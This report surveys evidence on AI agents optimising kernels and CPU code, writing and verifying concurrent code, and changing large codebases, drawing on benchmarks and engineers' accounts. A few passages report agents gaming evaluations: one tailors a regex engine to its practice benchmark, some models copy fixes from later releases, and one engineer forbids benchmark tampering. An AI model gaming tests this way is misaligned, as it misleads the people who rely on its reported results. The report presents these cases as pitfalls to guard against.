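The average of 4.40 for Amazon's kernels counts every problem equally, no matter how often a real model runs it. The gain for a whole model depends on how much of its running time each operation takes. Agarwal and colleagues apply Amdahl's law to each operation *i*, with *s* as its share of the running time and σ as its program speedup:

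share of time saved = Σ *s*ᵢ(1 − 1/σᵢ)

Making an operation 1.235 times as fast saves 0.6% of the total time if the operation takes up 3% of it, and 7.6% if it takes up 40%.

In their own test, GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of 56 KernelBench problems, all of them single operations. On 22 of the 56, the kernel was also faster than the best PyTorch version after an independent check, with a median speedup of 1.235x and a maximum of 3.057x. One fast kernel multiplied matrices whose result is zero below the diagonal and skipped that half, which PyTorch calculates and then throws away.

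The researchers then measured where real models spend their time. Transformers, the design behind most language models, spent 80% to 86% of it on matrix multiplication and attention when generating text. Engineers have tuned the code for both for years, and the study assumes that a model can't improve it. The operations that a generated kernel might speed up took 8.9% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter model and 16.8% in a 14-billion-parameter one. If 39% of the new kernels are faster and save the median amount, the total saving is

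16.8% × 0.39 × (1 − 1/1.235) ≈ 1.2%

for the smaller model and about 0.7% for the larger one. (The paper's table gives 2.5% and 1.3%, apparently because it applies the higher success rate and speedup from recommender systems to every model.)

Recommender systems, which predict what a user will click or buy, spend much of their time looking up rows in large tables. In the system Agarwal and colleagues measured, a single lookup kernel took 37.4% of the running time, and all the operations open to improvement took 58.2%. They wrote 12 new problems based on such operations, and AI-generated kernels beat the baseline on five (a share of 0.417), with a median speedup of 1.552. The projected saving in running time is 58.2% × 0.417 × (1 − 1/1.552), or 8.63%. The best kernel did eight lookups at once and wrote the combined result directly, which made it 6.9 times as fast as PyTorch, which runs these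 steps separately.

So the difference comes mostly from how well people had already tuned the code. Both percentages are projections, since nobody put the new kernels into a running model, and they cover one batch size per model on one type of processor. The 1% for transformers could rise if a longer search found faster kernels than GPT-5.6 did, but the two language models would save only 8.9% and 16.8% even if the improvable operations took no time.

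An agent can get around that ceiling by reorganising the whole model instead of replacing one operation at a time. Together AI says in *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* that its agents rewrite and fuse all the steps a model takes to produce a token. On a B200, a Llama model with about a billion parameters produced 2,118 tokens a second with the agents' code, compared with 1,649 with kernels that people had fused by hand. That is a 28% gain for the whole model, but the figures come from a company that sells the service. Fusion probably also helps a model this small more than the larger ones that Agarwal and colleagues measured, because small models spend a larger share of their time starting kernels and waiting for memory.

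Qu and colleagues plan to put their kernels into software that serves real models. They expect the software to speed up by less than the kernels themselves did, because it already uses well-tuned libraries.

### Speeding up CPU code

The same mistakes slow down programs on an ordinary processor. A program may fetch data from memory in a poor order, leave some cores idle or make threads wait for one another. *PerfCodeBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,854 tasks of this kind in C, C++, Go, Java, Python and CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU kernels. The tasks cover areas such as compression, parsing, data processing and parallel computing. Each has a slow but correct version, a faster version based on expert work, and an automatic test.

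A wrong answer gets an efficiency of zero. For a correct one, the formula measures how much of the gap between the slow and the expert version the model has closed:

efficiency = (T_slow − T_model) / (T_slow − T_expert), limited to the range 0 to 1

If the slow version takes 10 seconds and the expert version takes 4, a program that takes 7 seconds has an efficiency of 0.5. Efficiency is capped at 1, so a program that takes 2 seconds scores the same as the expert version, and the average can't show how far a model surpasses an expert.

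| Model | Correct | Correct and faster than the slow version | Matched or beat the expert (comparable tasks) | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5 | 61.8% | 59.6% | 61.6% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.6% | 65.8% | 43.2% | 65.1% |

The last two columns don't cover all the tasks. Kimi K2.6, for example, got only 3.9% of tasks right but matched the expert on 52% of "comparable" ones. If the comparable tasks are the ones a model got right, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 matched the expert on nearly the same share of all tasks, about 38% and 37%. The models did worst on parallel programs and GPU kernels. All of these models are now well behind the best, so the results, which date from early 2026 at the latest, don't show what the best current models can do.

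Agents that can test and revise their work do better. In October 2026, Budanaz and colleagues reported speedups of up to 4.2 times over tools that automatically spread a program across processor cores. A separate program checked the answers on hidden random inputs. When the researchers moved the programs to another machine, 93% to 99% of those without device-specific code still gave correct results, and the fast ones were mostly the same.

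Max Woolf, a data scientist, describes how to set up such a search in *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries* (Woolf, 2026). One project was a new Rust version of UMAP, an algorithm that condenses data with many columns into a simple map. Woolf first had Claude Opus 4.5 write benchmarks with small and large inputs, because a change that helps with 1,000 rows may hurt with 100,000. Criterion, a standard Rust tool, compared each run with the last and estimated whether the difference was more than noise.

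Woolf first told the agent to keep going until the code was as fast as it could be. The agent adjusted a few settings and stopped. It did much better with a definite target of making every benchmark at least 1.2 times as fast as a recorded starting point. Woolf also banned `unsafe` code and told the agent never to tamper with the benchmarks. With these rules, the agent passed the target and kept looking for improvements.

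Woolf reports total speedups of 2 to 20 times over the best existing approaches, depending on the type of program, with larger gains from each new generation of models. This is one person's account, and the agents wrote benchmarks as well as code. But Woolf published the prompts and results, so others can repeat the tests on their own data.

### How a badly chosen benchmark misleads

A program can be slower for its users even if it is much faster on every test in a benchmark. Luu's agent-built regular expression engine was 1.4 times as fast as regex, a well-tested Rust library, on the benchmark the agent practiced on. According to *The benchmarkpocalypse*, it was ten times slower than regex on a second set of searches the agent had never seen, excluding searches too slow to finish.

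Telling the agent that it would be judged on a hidden set worked better than just forbidding it to tailor its code to the benchmark. All the hidden searches then finished, and the engine was 2.4 times slower than regex overall. Some of those searches made little sense as tests, and on the ones Luu thought mattered, the engine was four times slower. A team can easily get this protection by withholding some real inputs from the agent, just as it would withhold some correctness tests.

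A benchmark can also mislead if its mix of tests differs from real use. Suppose a search tool spends 5 seconds a day on simple searches and 95 on complicated ones. If an agent makes the simple searches four times as fast and doesn't change the others, the total falls from 100 seconds to 96.25. A benchmark with only simple searches would show a fourfold speedup, but the user would save less than 4% of the time.

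*There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* (Luu) describes an agent that changed ripgrep, a tool that searches files for text, so that it compiled long searches to machine code while the normal search was already running. A few very simple searches became two to four times as fast. On representative searches from Luu's own history, the gain was about 7%.

The choice of baseline can change a result just as much. Amazon's kernels were 11.2 times as fast as code from PyTorch's compiler on Amazon's own machines, but 4.47 times as fast as NVIDIA's optimised versions on the benchmark's machines. Both figures are for the same kernels on 10 November, a day before the measurement of 4.40. NVIDIA's versions were about twice as fast as the compiler's code, and the processors in Amazon's machines ran at a higher clock speed than the benchmark's. Qu and colleagues consider the comparison with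 NVIDIA's versions the one that matters.

Luu found even the 7% gain in ripgrep worthwhile because it took only a few minutes of typing. Luu used to skip many optimisations that promised 2% but needed days of checking, and now estimates that such work often takes a thousandth or less of the human time it once did. Nobody has measured this in a trial, and the estimate is mostly a comparison with work Luu would never have done by hand.

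## Writing lock-free and other concurrent code

A concurrent program can give the right answer a thousand times and then fail on the same input, because its threads may run in a different order each time. An interleaving is one possible order of all the threads' steps. If two threads take ten steps each, the interleaving depends only on which ten of the twenty places go to the first thread, so the number of interleavings is

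20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

A third thread with ten steps raises the number to about 5.6 trillion.

Each test run covers one interleaving of the threads' steps, and repeated runs tend to cover similar ones. An operating system usually lets a thread run for many thousands of steps before interrupting it, so tests may almost never trigger a bug that requires an interruption between two particular steps.

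Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti (2026), in *Mizzle*, give the example of a small stack in OCaml. To push a value, a thread reads the current list, builds a new list with the value in front and installs it with a compare-and-swap. This operation replaces a value in memory only if it still equals an expected value, and no other thread can act between the comparison and the replacement. The expected value should be the list the thread read at the start. The faulty version reads the list again just before the swap and uses that as the expected value, so the check almost always succeeds, even if another thread has changed the list since the first read. If two threads both start from an empty stack, one can install a list containing 1 and the other can then overwrite it with a list containing only 2, which loses the 1.

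In a test where two threads each push a value and then pop one, this fault often takes more than a thousand runs to appear.

Locks remove most of the interleavings. If both threads must hold the same lock for all ten of their steps, only two orders remain. People build lock-free code from atomic operations, which are indivisible reads, writes and swaps. Vyukov, Ghemawat and colleagues, who include well-known experts on C++ concurrency, tell programmers "do not use atomic operations" and recommend existing, well-tested components, or locks if no component fits.

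But waiting for a lock can delay urgent work. *Formally Verified Lock-Free Software Transactional Memory for Scientific Measurement* (Kitagawa, 2026) describes software that runs physics experiments. A slow script holding a lock could delay data collection long enough to lose measurements, so Kitagawa's program shares its data without locks.

### A flag that arrives before its data

Counting interleavings assumes that each thread's steps take effect in the order in which the programmer wrote them. Compilers and processors often change this order to make programs faster. In this C++ example, one thread writes a number and then sets a flag, and another waits for the flag and prints the number:

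```cpp
int data = 0;
std::atomic<bool> ready{false};

// Writer
data = 42;
ready.store(true, std::memory_order_relaxed);

// Reader
while (!ready.load(std::memory_order_relaxed)) { }
print(data);
```

Relaxed ordering makes each access to the flag indivisible, but it promises nothing about the order of the flag and the data.

An x86 processor, the usual type in servers, shows one thread's writes to other threads in order, and also keeps each thread's reads in order. If the compiler leaves the lines as they are, the reader always prints 42. An ARM processor, the type in phones and recent Macs, allows this sequence:

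1. The writer's new flag reaches the reader, while the 42 is still on its way.
2. The reader finds the flag set and leaves the loop.
3. The reader reads `data`, gets 0 and prints it.
4. The 42 arrives.

An ARM processor running the reader may also fetch `data` before checking the flag, with the same result. The survey *Weak Memory Model Formalisms* (2025) lists this outcome as impossible on x86 but possible on ARM and under the rules of the C language. C++ has very similar rules, so the program is wrong even on x86, where a compiler could cause the same outcome by swapping the writer's two lines.

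The repair changes the ordering on both sides:

```cpp
ready.store(true, std::memory_order_release);       // writer
while (!ready.load(std::memory_order_acquire)) { }  // reader
```

The release store keeps the writer's earlier memory accesses before it, and the acquire load keeps the reader's later accesses after it. A reader that finds the flag set therefore also reads 42 from `data`. With only the release store, the reader could still read `data` before the flag. On x86 the fix adds no instructions, but it stops the compiler from reordering these accesses.

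Release and acquire ordering can still be too weak. Suppose `x` and `y` start at 0. Thread 1 sets `x` to 1 and then reads `y`, while thread 2 sets `y` to 1 and then reads `x`. In every interleaving, at least one thread reads 1. On real processors, including x86, both can read 0, because each write may wait in a buffer while the following read goes ahead. C++ programmers can prevent this by using sequentially consistent ordering, the default, for all four operations.

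Arm's *When a barrier does not block* describes a failure in which programmers assumed acquire ordering guaranteed more than it does. A library for ring buffers, which are fixed-size queues, corrupted its data only when a compiler option allowed a newer and weaker acquire instruction. The test program then reported too many free slots and too many stored items. A coding agent could test its code on an ARM machine, see every test pass, and still leave a bug that appears when the compiler settings change.

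### A pointer that looks unchanged

A common lock-free stack keeps a pointer, `head`, to its top node, and each node has a pointer to the next one. Leaving out the check for an empty stack, a thread pops a node like this:

```cpp
Node* old  = head.load();
Node* next = old->next;
if (head.compare_exchange_strong(old, next)) return old;
```

The last line is a compare-and-swap. It moves `head` to the next node only if `head` still points to the node the thread read at the start. If another thread has changed `head`, the swap fails and the thread tries again.

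Suppose the stack contains nodes A, B and C, with A on top:

| Step | What happens | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thread 1 starts a pop, reads A as the top and B as the next node, and pauses | A → B → C |
| 2 | Thread 2 pops A and frees its memory | B → C |
| 3 | Thread 2 pops B and frees its memory | C |
| 4 | Thread 2 pushes a new value, and its node gets A's old address | A → C |
| 5 | Thread 1 finds A's address in `head`, so its swap succeeds and sets `head` to B | B, which is freed memory |

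The stack now starts at freed memory, and C is lost. Programmers call this the ABA problem because the pointer went from A to another value and back to A. The compare-and-swap worked correctly, since it checks only whether the address is the same, not whether anything changed in the meantime. The code uses C++'s strictest memory ordering, so ordering is not the cause either.

One fix is to store a version number next to the pointer and increment it at every change. Thread 1 reads A with version 5. After two pops and a push, `head` contains A with version 8, so the swap fails. The pointer and version must change in a single operation, which requires either a slower double-width swap or unused bits in the pointer. A 16-bit version number returns to its old value after exactly 65,536 changes while thread 1 is paused.

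### Freeing memory safely

The version number prevents the wrong swap but not a read from freed memory. Thread 1 reads the address of A and then looks inside A for the next node. If thread 2 frees A between these two steps, thread 1 reads memory that may already belong to another part of the program. Before freeing a node, a thread must make sure that no other thread can still use it, a problem called safe memory reclamation.

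In languages with garbage collection, such as Java and OCaml, the runtime does this work. It does not reuse A's address while thread 1 has a pointer to it, which also prevents the ABA error unless the program recycles its own nodes. In C, C++ and Rust, programmers mostly choose between three methods.

With hazard pointers, each thread announces the address of the node it is about to use. A thread that has removed a node checks all the announcements and postpones freeing the node if its address appears there. After announcing A, the reader must check that A is still on top of the stack, because another thread may have removed A and checked the announcements just before the announcement. This check depends on strict memory ordering, because the reader writes its announcement and then reads `head`, while the remover changes `head` and then reads the announcements. As in the example with `x`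 and `y`, weak ordering could let each thread miss the other's write.

With epochs, threads record when they begin and end an operation. The program frees a removed node only after every thread that was active at its removal has finished its operation. This is usually faster than hazard pointers because threads don't announce every node they use, but one stalled thread can stop the program from freeing any memory.

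With reference counting, each object has a count of its users, and the last user frees it. In a simple version, a thread can read a pointer, and another thread can free the object before the first has raised the count. Kitagawa's program solves this with a small counter inside the pointer. Objects start at addresses divisible by eight, so the last three bits of a pointer would otherwise be zero and can store a count from 0 to 7. A thread reads the pointer and raises this count in a single compare-and-swap. While the thread keeps its reference, no new object can get the same address, so the ABA error can't occur.

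C++ has had a standard atomic shared pointer since 2020, but Kitagawa notes that the major standard libraries still implement it with locks.

### What each tool can establish

| Tool | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test | These runs gave right results on this machine | Rare interleavings, and reorderings on other processors |
| Race detector, such as ThreadSanitizer | The tool found no data race in these runs | Races in other runs, and faults that involve only atomic operations |
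| Interleaving checker, such as loom for Rust | No interleaving breaks a small test, within set limits | Anything the test doesn't check, and larger cases |
| Memory-model checker, such as GenMC for C and C++ | No execution that the memory model allows breaks a small test | Larger cases, which take too long to explore |
| Linearizability checker | Every recorded set of calls fits some valid order | Calls and timings that nobody recorded |
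| TLA+ model checker | A small model of the design never breaks its rules | Differences between the model and the code |

A race detector would catch the faulty flag even on x86. ThreadSanitizer checks whether anything forces the write to `data` to come before the read, so it can report the race even when the reader prints the right number. When Moine and colleagues ran it 100 times on each of 34 small programs with a known race, it found 31, though it reported two of those in fewer than 5% of runs. In one of the programs it missed, the main thread finished its part before the second thread started. In another, the library's default settings ran both conflicting steps on the same thread.

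Interleaving checkers run a test repeatedly with a different order each time, skipping orders that can't change the result to save time. If only one of the ten steps in each thread touches shared data, just two of the 184,756 interleavings matter. Loom can also simulate some memory reordering, so it can catch faults like the one in the flag example. To expose the ABA error, a test must include enough pushes and pops to reuse a node. Otherwise, the checker will miss the error even after exploring every order.

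Linearizability requires each operation on a shared structure to appear to happen at one instant between its start and its end. *Mechanized Metatheory of Forward Reasoning for End-to-End Linearizability Proofs* (Kent, Yavuz and Jayanti, 2025) calls it the "gold standard" for concurrent data structures. Suppose two threads push 1 and 2 onto a stack. After both pushes finish, one pop returns 2 and the next reports that the stack is empty. The stack is not linearizable, because the second pop should have returned 1. The result would be allowed if the push of 1 were still running when the second pop finished, because that push could then take effect after both pops.

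TLA+ is a language for describing designs. Its model checker, TLC, explores every state of a small model, so it can help find flaws in a protocol before anyone writes the code. Most TLA+ models treat each step as taking effect everywhere at once, so a model of the flag example would pass.

### Writing the code with an agent

There is little evidence on how well the best current AI models write lock-free code. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of how well these models build lock-free data structures from scratch or predict which outcomes a memory model allows.

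The closest benchmark for writing concurrent code tested older models on easier tasks. In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 115 Java problems based on a textbook and explored each program's thread interleavings within set limits. GPT-5 did best, solving 77% at the first attempt. Most of the problems call for locks and library classes, and the models could not test and revise their programs, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current agent would write a lock-free queue. The researchers also read 115 of the programs that passed and found mistakes in nine, such as threads that never exchanged any data.

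Kitagawa's August 2026 report is the most detailed account by an engineer of using newer models. The lock-free code had been in use for 16 years. Kitagawa used Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 to draft the TLA+ models, the memory-model tests and some of the stress tests from the C++ source, then reviewed all the models and scripts. The checkers produced the pass or fail results. This division of work is sensible because a false claim by Claude can't turn a failed check into a pass. However, a TLA+ model of the wrong design can still pass, so someone has to compare it with the code.

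Kitagawa split the program into two layers because a single model would have had too many states. For the upper layer, TLC finished nearly all the checks with two threads. With three threads it completed some cases, the largest with 541 million states, but the general case took too long. The TLA+ models left out the shortcuts that make the C++ code fast, so Kitagawa used stress tests with up to 128 threads to look for faults in those shortcuts.

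Those tests reproduced livelock in the old version, a fault in which threads keep retrying and none finishes. On an Intel machine with 32 or more threads under heavy contention, no update completed within three seconds in any of three runs. On an Apple ARM machine, the same code became much slower but kept working. The revised version, which gives priority to the oldest operation, completed about 1.2 million updates a second on the Intel machine with 128 threads. ARM exposes more ordering faults than x86, but here the code stopped completely only on the x86 machines, so testing on both is worthwhile. Kitagawa doesn't report how much time Claude saved.

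*Building frontrun with Claude* (lucaswiman, March 2026) reports that Claude wrote nearly all the code of an interleaving checker, a tool for testing concurrent Python code. The checker skips redundant execution orders and automatically detects when the program reads files or uses the network. The work took about two weeks of spare time. The programmer, lucaswiman, estimates that it would have taken years without Claude, but this is one person's guess about a project they would probably not have done by hand. The checker is also easier to check than a lock-free structure, because a developer can run it on programs with known bugs.

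For most teams, it still makes sense to have the agent use an existing library, as Vyukov and colleagues recommend. If no library is suitable, the agent can write the data structure along with small tests for an interleaving or memory-model checker. A good way to check that these tests catch bugs is to change `release` to `relaxed` in the code and see whether they fail.

### Finding bugs in existing code

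The evidence on reviewing concurrent code is better, because one failing execution is enough to show that a bug is real. *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) combines an agent with a scheduler that controls the order in which a program's threads run. The agent looks at which threads touched which data in ordinary runs, reads the relevant code and suggests how it might fail. It then writes a plan that sets the order of a few important steps, which the scheduler follows while choosing the other steps at random. If the program crashes, anyone can replay the recorded order.

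One bug they found was in SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine of the Firefox browser. The engine keeps a list of compiled code blocks and a separate flag that records whether the list contains any. One function removed a block while holding a lock but updated the flag only after releasing it. A thread could remove the last block and pause before updating the flag. If another thread then added a block and set the flag to true, the first thread would set it back to false when it resumed, even though the list was not empty. The engine then skipped a safety check, and a bad memory access crashed the program instead of producing an ordinary error. The bug occurred only if the thread was interrupted at one particular statement, and the scheduler could force that interruption once the agent had identified the statement.

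In a test with 1,500 planted bugs and a limit of five hours for each program, the agent found 769 bugs and the best tool without a language model found 731. Each tool ran only once, so the 38-bug difference is weak evidence that the agent is better overall. The agent needed far fewer executions, but its reasoning made it much slower on small programs, where it took a median of about seven minutes to find a bug.

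The procedure around the model made a clearer difference. The full system found 68 of 100 bugs planted in five versions of a video encoder, while a general agent with the same model and scheduler found 46 and random scheduling found 30. Zhang and colleagues also found six previously unknown bugs in two Mozilla projects, and Mozilla's developers fixed the three in SpiderMonkey. The system detects only crashes, hangs and failed assertions, so it would miss a bug that just makes a program print the wrong result, such as 0 instead of 42.

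Moine and colleagues looked for that kind of silent error with a more recent model, Claude Opus 5.5. They had an agent search Saturn, a library of lock-free structures for OCaml, for operations that were not linearizable. It found two previously unknown bugs. In one, an insertion into a queue with a maximum size adds its node before updating the marker for the end of the queue, so another thread that checks at that moment whether the queue is full can wrongly get "no".

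The other bug affected the function that counts the items in a hash table or a skip list. The count could include a removal but not the insertion before it. A three-thread script written to provoke this error triggered it in only about 1 of 20,000 runs, so a team would need about 60,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

These are real bugs in a published library, but nobody knows how many others the agent missed. Columbia's DAPLab is building a benchmark that could help answer this, *ConcurBugBench*, in which agents must locate, trigger and repair about 200 real concurrency bugs in four languages. As of July 2026 it was in development and had no published results.

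Models may also help people understand concurrent code before they change it. LWN, a news site about Linux, quotes Paul McKenney, who has worked on the kernel's concurrency code for decades. He concluded that better comments alone can't let a newcomer understand kernel code instantly, and suggested software assistance such as Claude. This is his opinion rather than a measurement of how well Claude explains code.

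### Proving that a bug exists

A language model can also describe a convincing race that can't happen, and maintainers waste time looking for it. A failing test is good evidence of a race, but the test may need thousands of runs before it fails. Moine and colleagues therefore require the agent to prove that the bug is real. The proof follows one interleaving step by step until the error occurs, and the proof assistant Rocq checks the proof.

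They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the 34 programs with races and 23 data structures with planted linearizability bugs. The agent proved every bug in all three attempts, at an average cost of $0.43 for a race and $0.71 for a linearizability bug. The programs had 4 to 62 lines. The researchers told the agent that each program was wrong, though not where, so the experiment measures how well it can prove a suspected bug, not how often it would raise a false alarm. The method also assumes that steps take effect in order, so it can't handle the flag example.

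### Proving that code is correct

To prove that concurrent code is correct, an agent has to cover every interleaving instead of finding one that fails. In *VerusWeave*, Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) tested this with Verus, the proof tool for Rust. They removed parts of finished proofs of real concurrent code, such as locks, queues and a memory allocator, and gave agents 20 minutes to fill the gaps without changing the program or the property to prove.

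Four agent programs running GPT-5.6 Luna each filled 75% to 85% of 75 single proof gaps. When the researchers removed all the selected proofs from a module at once, the agents completed only 29% to 47% of 17 modules. All seven gaps that no agent filled involved atomic operations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later filled five of those seven, but it completed only one of the seven modules that were still unsolved. The best current models would probably do better than these two.

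In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) had much more success with Claude Opus 4.7. Their main test was Iris, a mathematical framework for proofs about concurrent programs. Claude Code proved all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) in the core of Iris, and another 217 about Rust library types such as `Mutex`, which provides a lock. The agent could try each lemma up to thirty times, and a checker rejected proofs that skipped a step.

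The two results are hard to compare because the models, time limits and tasks differed. Iris's developers had already done an important part of the work by choosing thousands of lemmas that build on one another, so the agent always had a precise statement to prove and earlier results to use. Their proofs have also been public for years, and the model may have learned from them. The Iris result is strong evidence that an agent can carry out a planned proof, but weaker evidence that it could plan one for a new lock-free structure.

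In a project from September 2026, agents also write more of the plan. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes many Claude Code agents working in parallel on machine-checked proofs about xv6, a small teaching operating system. Each agent has its own copy of the files, and the agents share what they learn through the project's repository. They write proofs and also change the specifications of individual functions.

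A wrong specification can make a proof worthless. The project guards against this by requiring all the separate proofs to fit together into one theorem about the whole kernel. If an agent's specification of the memory allocator conflicts with the code that uses it, Rocq rejects that theorem. This lets people concentrate on checking the final theorem's statement and assumptions.

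## Changing a large established system

To add a feature to a mature compiler, a kernel or a cluster manager (software that runs programs across many machines), an agent must first find every place in the existing code that the feature affects, and the request rarely names these places. By contrast, an agent writing a new compiler decides where everything goes, and an agent porting a program can follow the old one file by file.

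Suppose the maintainers of a programming language accept a proposal for a new operator, `??`. The expression `a ?? b` gives `a` unless `a` is missing, and only then evaluates `b`. The one-page proposal explains this but names no files. An agent looks at how the compiler handles `or`, which can also skip its right side, and adds `??` beside it in the parser, type checker and code generator, and all the tests pass.

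But the optimiser also needs to know about the new operator. If a loop repeats a calculation that always gives the same result, the optimiser does it once, before the loop starts. This is safe only if the loop would have done the calculation anyway, so the optimiser consults a list of operators that may skip their right side. The list is in another file. A search for `or` returns thousands of matches, and the agent opened only the likeliest ones. Someone then writes this:

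```text
for order in orders:
    total = total + (order.price ?? budget / count)
```

If every order has a price, the program should never divide. The optimised version divides before the loop starts, so it crashes if `count` is 0. Differential testing with and without optimisation could catch this, but only if one of the tests uses `??` with a right side that fails when evaluated.

A compiler can sometimes find the places that need updating. In Rust, if a programmer adds an operator, code that lists every operator separately won't compile until it handles the new one. A catch-all case for "any other operator" removes that protection, and old code often contains one.

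Experienced programmers miss such dependencies too, as PostgreSQL's developers did when they let some updates skip BRIN indexes. In a kernel, changing a shared function can also affect drivers that the programmer lacks the hardware to test.

### From a proposal to a working change

*Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents make changes of this kind. Its benchmark, LoLBench, from September 2026, has 100 tasks from 29 open-source systems, including the Java platform OpenJDK and the cluster manager Kubernetes. Each task starts with an enhancement proposal, a document in which developers describe what a new feature should do and broadly how it should work. One proposal is for a new parser in CPython, the standard version of Python. It describes the parser at length, but the agent has to work out how to connect it to the rest of CPython.

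The proposals average about 5,000 words, and the systems average 2.4 million lines of code. The developers who originally implemented the proposals changed an average of about 5,500 lines in 65 files. The proposals mention only 7.3% of the classes those developers changed by name, compared with 38.7% in FeatureBench, an earlier benchmark that gives agents detailed specifications.

Each task has regression tests and new tests for the feature. To check the projects' own feature tests, the researchers made 1,688 faulty versions of the developers' solutions. The tests caught 61% of these versions. After the researchers added 754 tests, the suite caught 96%. A team that relied on the original tests could therefore have accepted many incomplete changes.

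Combining six models with five harnesses gave 28 working agents. Each agent had one attempt per task, with up to six hours and no internet access. Claude Opus 5 did best, resolving 14% of the tasks with each of two harnesses, Claude Code and the simpler mini-SWE-agent. The median agent resolved 2%.

An agent resolves a task only if it passes all of the task's tests, so the score leaves out partial progress. Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 52.7% of the new tests and completed 26.3% of the sections in the proposals that described a feature to build. It also failed 27% of the regression tests, all of which the unchanged programs pass. Some of these failures may come from changes that stopped a program from building, which makes every test fail.

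This agent took an average of 58 minutes per attempt, at a cost of about $15. METR's trials in mature repositories measured how long people take, but the benchmark did not.

Some tasks may not have contained enough information, which would lower the scores, because developers often settle details in emails and reviews that the agents never saw. The models may also have seen some of the solutions in training, which would raise the scores. For example, the proposal for the new Python parser dates from 2020, and the finished code is public.

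### Finding the code that has to change

Localisation, or finding the code that a change affects, took up 60% of the agents' steps before their first complete attempt. Peng and colleagues also compared the files each agent opened and edited with those the original developers had changed. The most thorough agent opened 86% of those files, but no agent edited more than 65% of them. Some agents therefore read files without realising that they had to change.

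The researchers then divided the blame for each failed task among its likely causes. Localisation failures accounted for about a third of the total, more than any other cause, and mistakes in the edits themselves accounted for 27%. In nearly all the localisation failures, the agent had found some of the right files and missed others.

This breakdown may overcount localisation failures, because an automatic rule recorded one when an agent edited only some of the files in the developers' solution. An agent that chose a different but reasonable design could leave some of those files unedited and then fail for an unrelated reason.

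A second experiment gives better evidence because it changed what the agents knew. The researchers added a file tree and a description of the programming interfaces to each proposal, both taken from the developers' solution. They tested three agents:

| Agent | Tasks resolved from the proposal alone | With the file tree and interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 14% | 34% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 25% |
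| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1% | 17% |

With a good plan, DeepSeek V4 Flash did about as well at $0.90 a task as Opus 5 did without one at $15. For changes like these, a good plan may make up for using a cheaper model.

But the added material also included design decisions, such as how to divide the feature into functions, so the gain doesn't come from localisation alone. In real work, someone has to make those decisions before the code exists, and making them is often much of the job. Even with the added material, the best agent failed two-thirds of the tasks.

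### Why the results don't compare web and systems work

Agents passed a larger share of the new tests in C, C++ and Rust than in Go, Java or TypeScript. This looks like evidence that low-level code is easier for them, until one checks which projects the tasks came from:

| Language | Tasks | Projects with the most tasks | New tests passed, average of 28 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | 7 | PHP (4), Apache Arrow (2) | 48.5% |
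| Rust | 8 | Rust (4), Apache DataFusion (2) | 46.3% |
| Python | 25 | CPython (18) | 31.7% |
| TypeScript | 4 | TypeScript (4) | 21.7% |
| Go | 18 | Kubernetes (7), OpenTofu (4) | 13.5% |
| Java | 36 | OpenJDK (14), Apache Flink (13) | 6.0% |

All four TypeScript tasks concern the TypeScript compiler, although the language is commonly used for web applications. The four C tasks ask for changes to the program that runs PHP, a language that many websites use. Only three of the 100 tasks concern web frameworks (Django, FastAPI and ASP.NET Core), which are themselves software that other software runs on. None of the tasks resembles adding a filtered list to an invoicing application.

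The language labels are also crude, because Peng and colleagues gave every task in a project the same label. CPython counts as Python although its core is written in C, and OpenJDK counts as Java although its virtual machine is written in C++. OpenJDK is also the largest system in the benchmark, at 7.7 million lines, so the low score for Java may reflect project size more than the language.

The groups are too small for firm comparisons. There are only seven tasks in C and C++, so a single task changes the share resolved by 14 percentage points. Opus 5 resolved one of the seven in the OpenCode harness and none in Claude Code, while in Python it resolved two tasks in OpenCode and eight in Claude Code. The results therefore don't show whether systems work is easier or harder for agents than web work.

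### Newer models

The original LoLBench results do not include Claude Opus 5.5, any of the Fable models or GPT-6 Astra, and nobody appears to have published scores for them since. All of them would probably do better than Opus 5, but it is hard to say by how much.

The nearest available comparison is Senior SWE-bench, which has 100 tasks from real pull requests in 12 production repositories. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) lists tasks that include complex features, migrations, bugs and performance problems. The scoring requires good engineering judgement as well as correct code. On Snorkel AI's *agentic Coding LEADERBOARDS*, Opus 5.5 scored 39.3%, GPT-6 Astra 36.8% and Fable 5.1 34.7%. These results suggest that newer models still fail most difficult changes to established code, but the tasks differ too much from LoLBench's to compare the scores directly.

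Snorkel AI also removed five tasks from the score after it caught models copying fixes from later releases of the same software. The agents in LoLBench had no internet access, so they could not do this.

### AI-written patches in the Linux kernel

Unlike in a benchmark, somebody in an open-source project has to read a wrong solution before rejecting it. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, send patches (proposed changes) to the maintainer responsible for the part of the code they want to change. The maintainers pass the patches they accept to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and releases each new version.

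The number of patches grew quickly during 2026. In March, Kicinski (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Networking for v7.0-rc3*, sent Torvalds a batch of networking changes almost twice the usual size. Kicinski suspected that AI tools were helping people fix problems they would once have ignored, but noted that the data didn't clearly support this. Phoronix's *Linux 7.3 Network Changes Merged But Developers "Completely Overwhelmed" Due To AI/LLMs* reports that by August the networking maintainers were "completely overwhelmed", and that many of the fixes from AI agents were not very important. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* reports that in the same month Torvalds called oversized test versions of the kernel a "new normal" and attributed the many fixes to reviews by AI tools.

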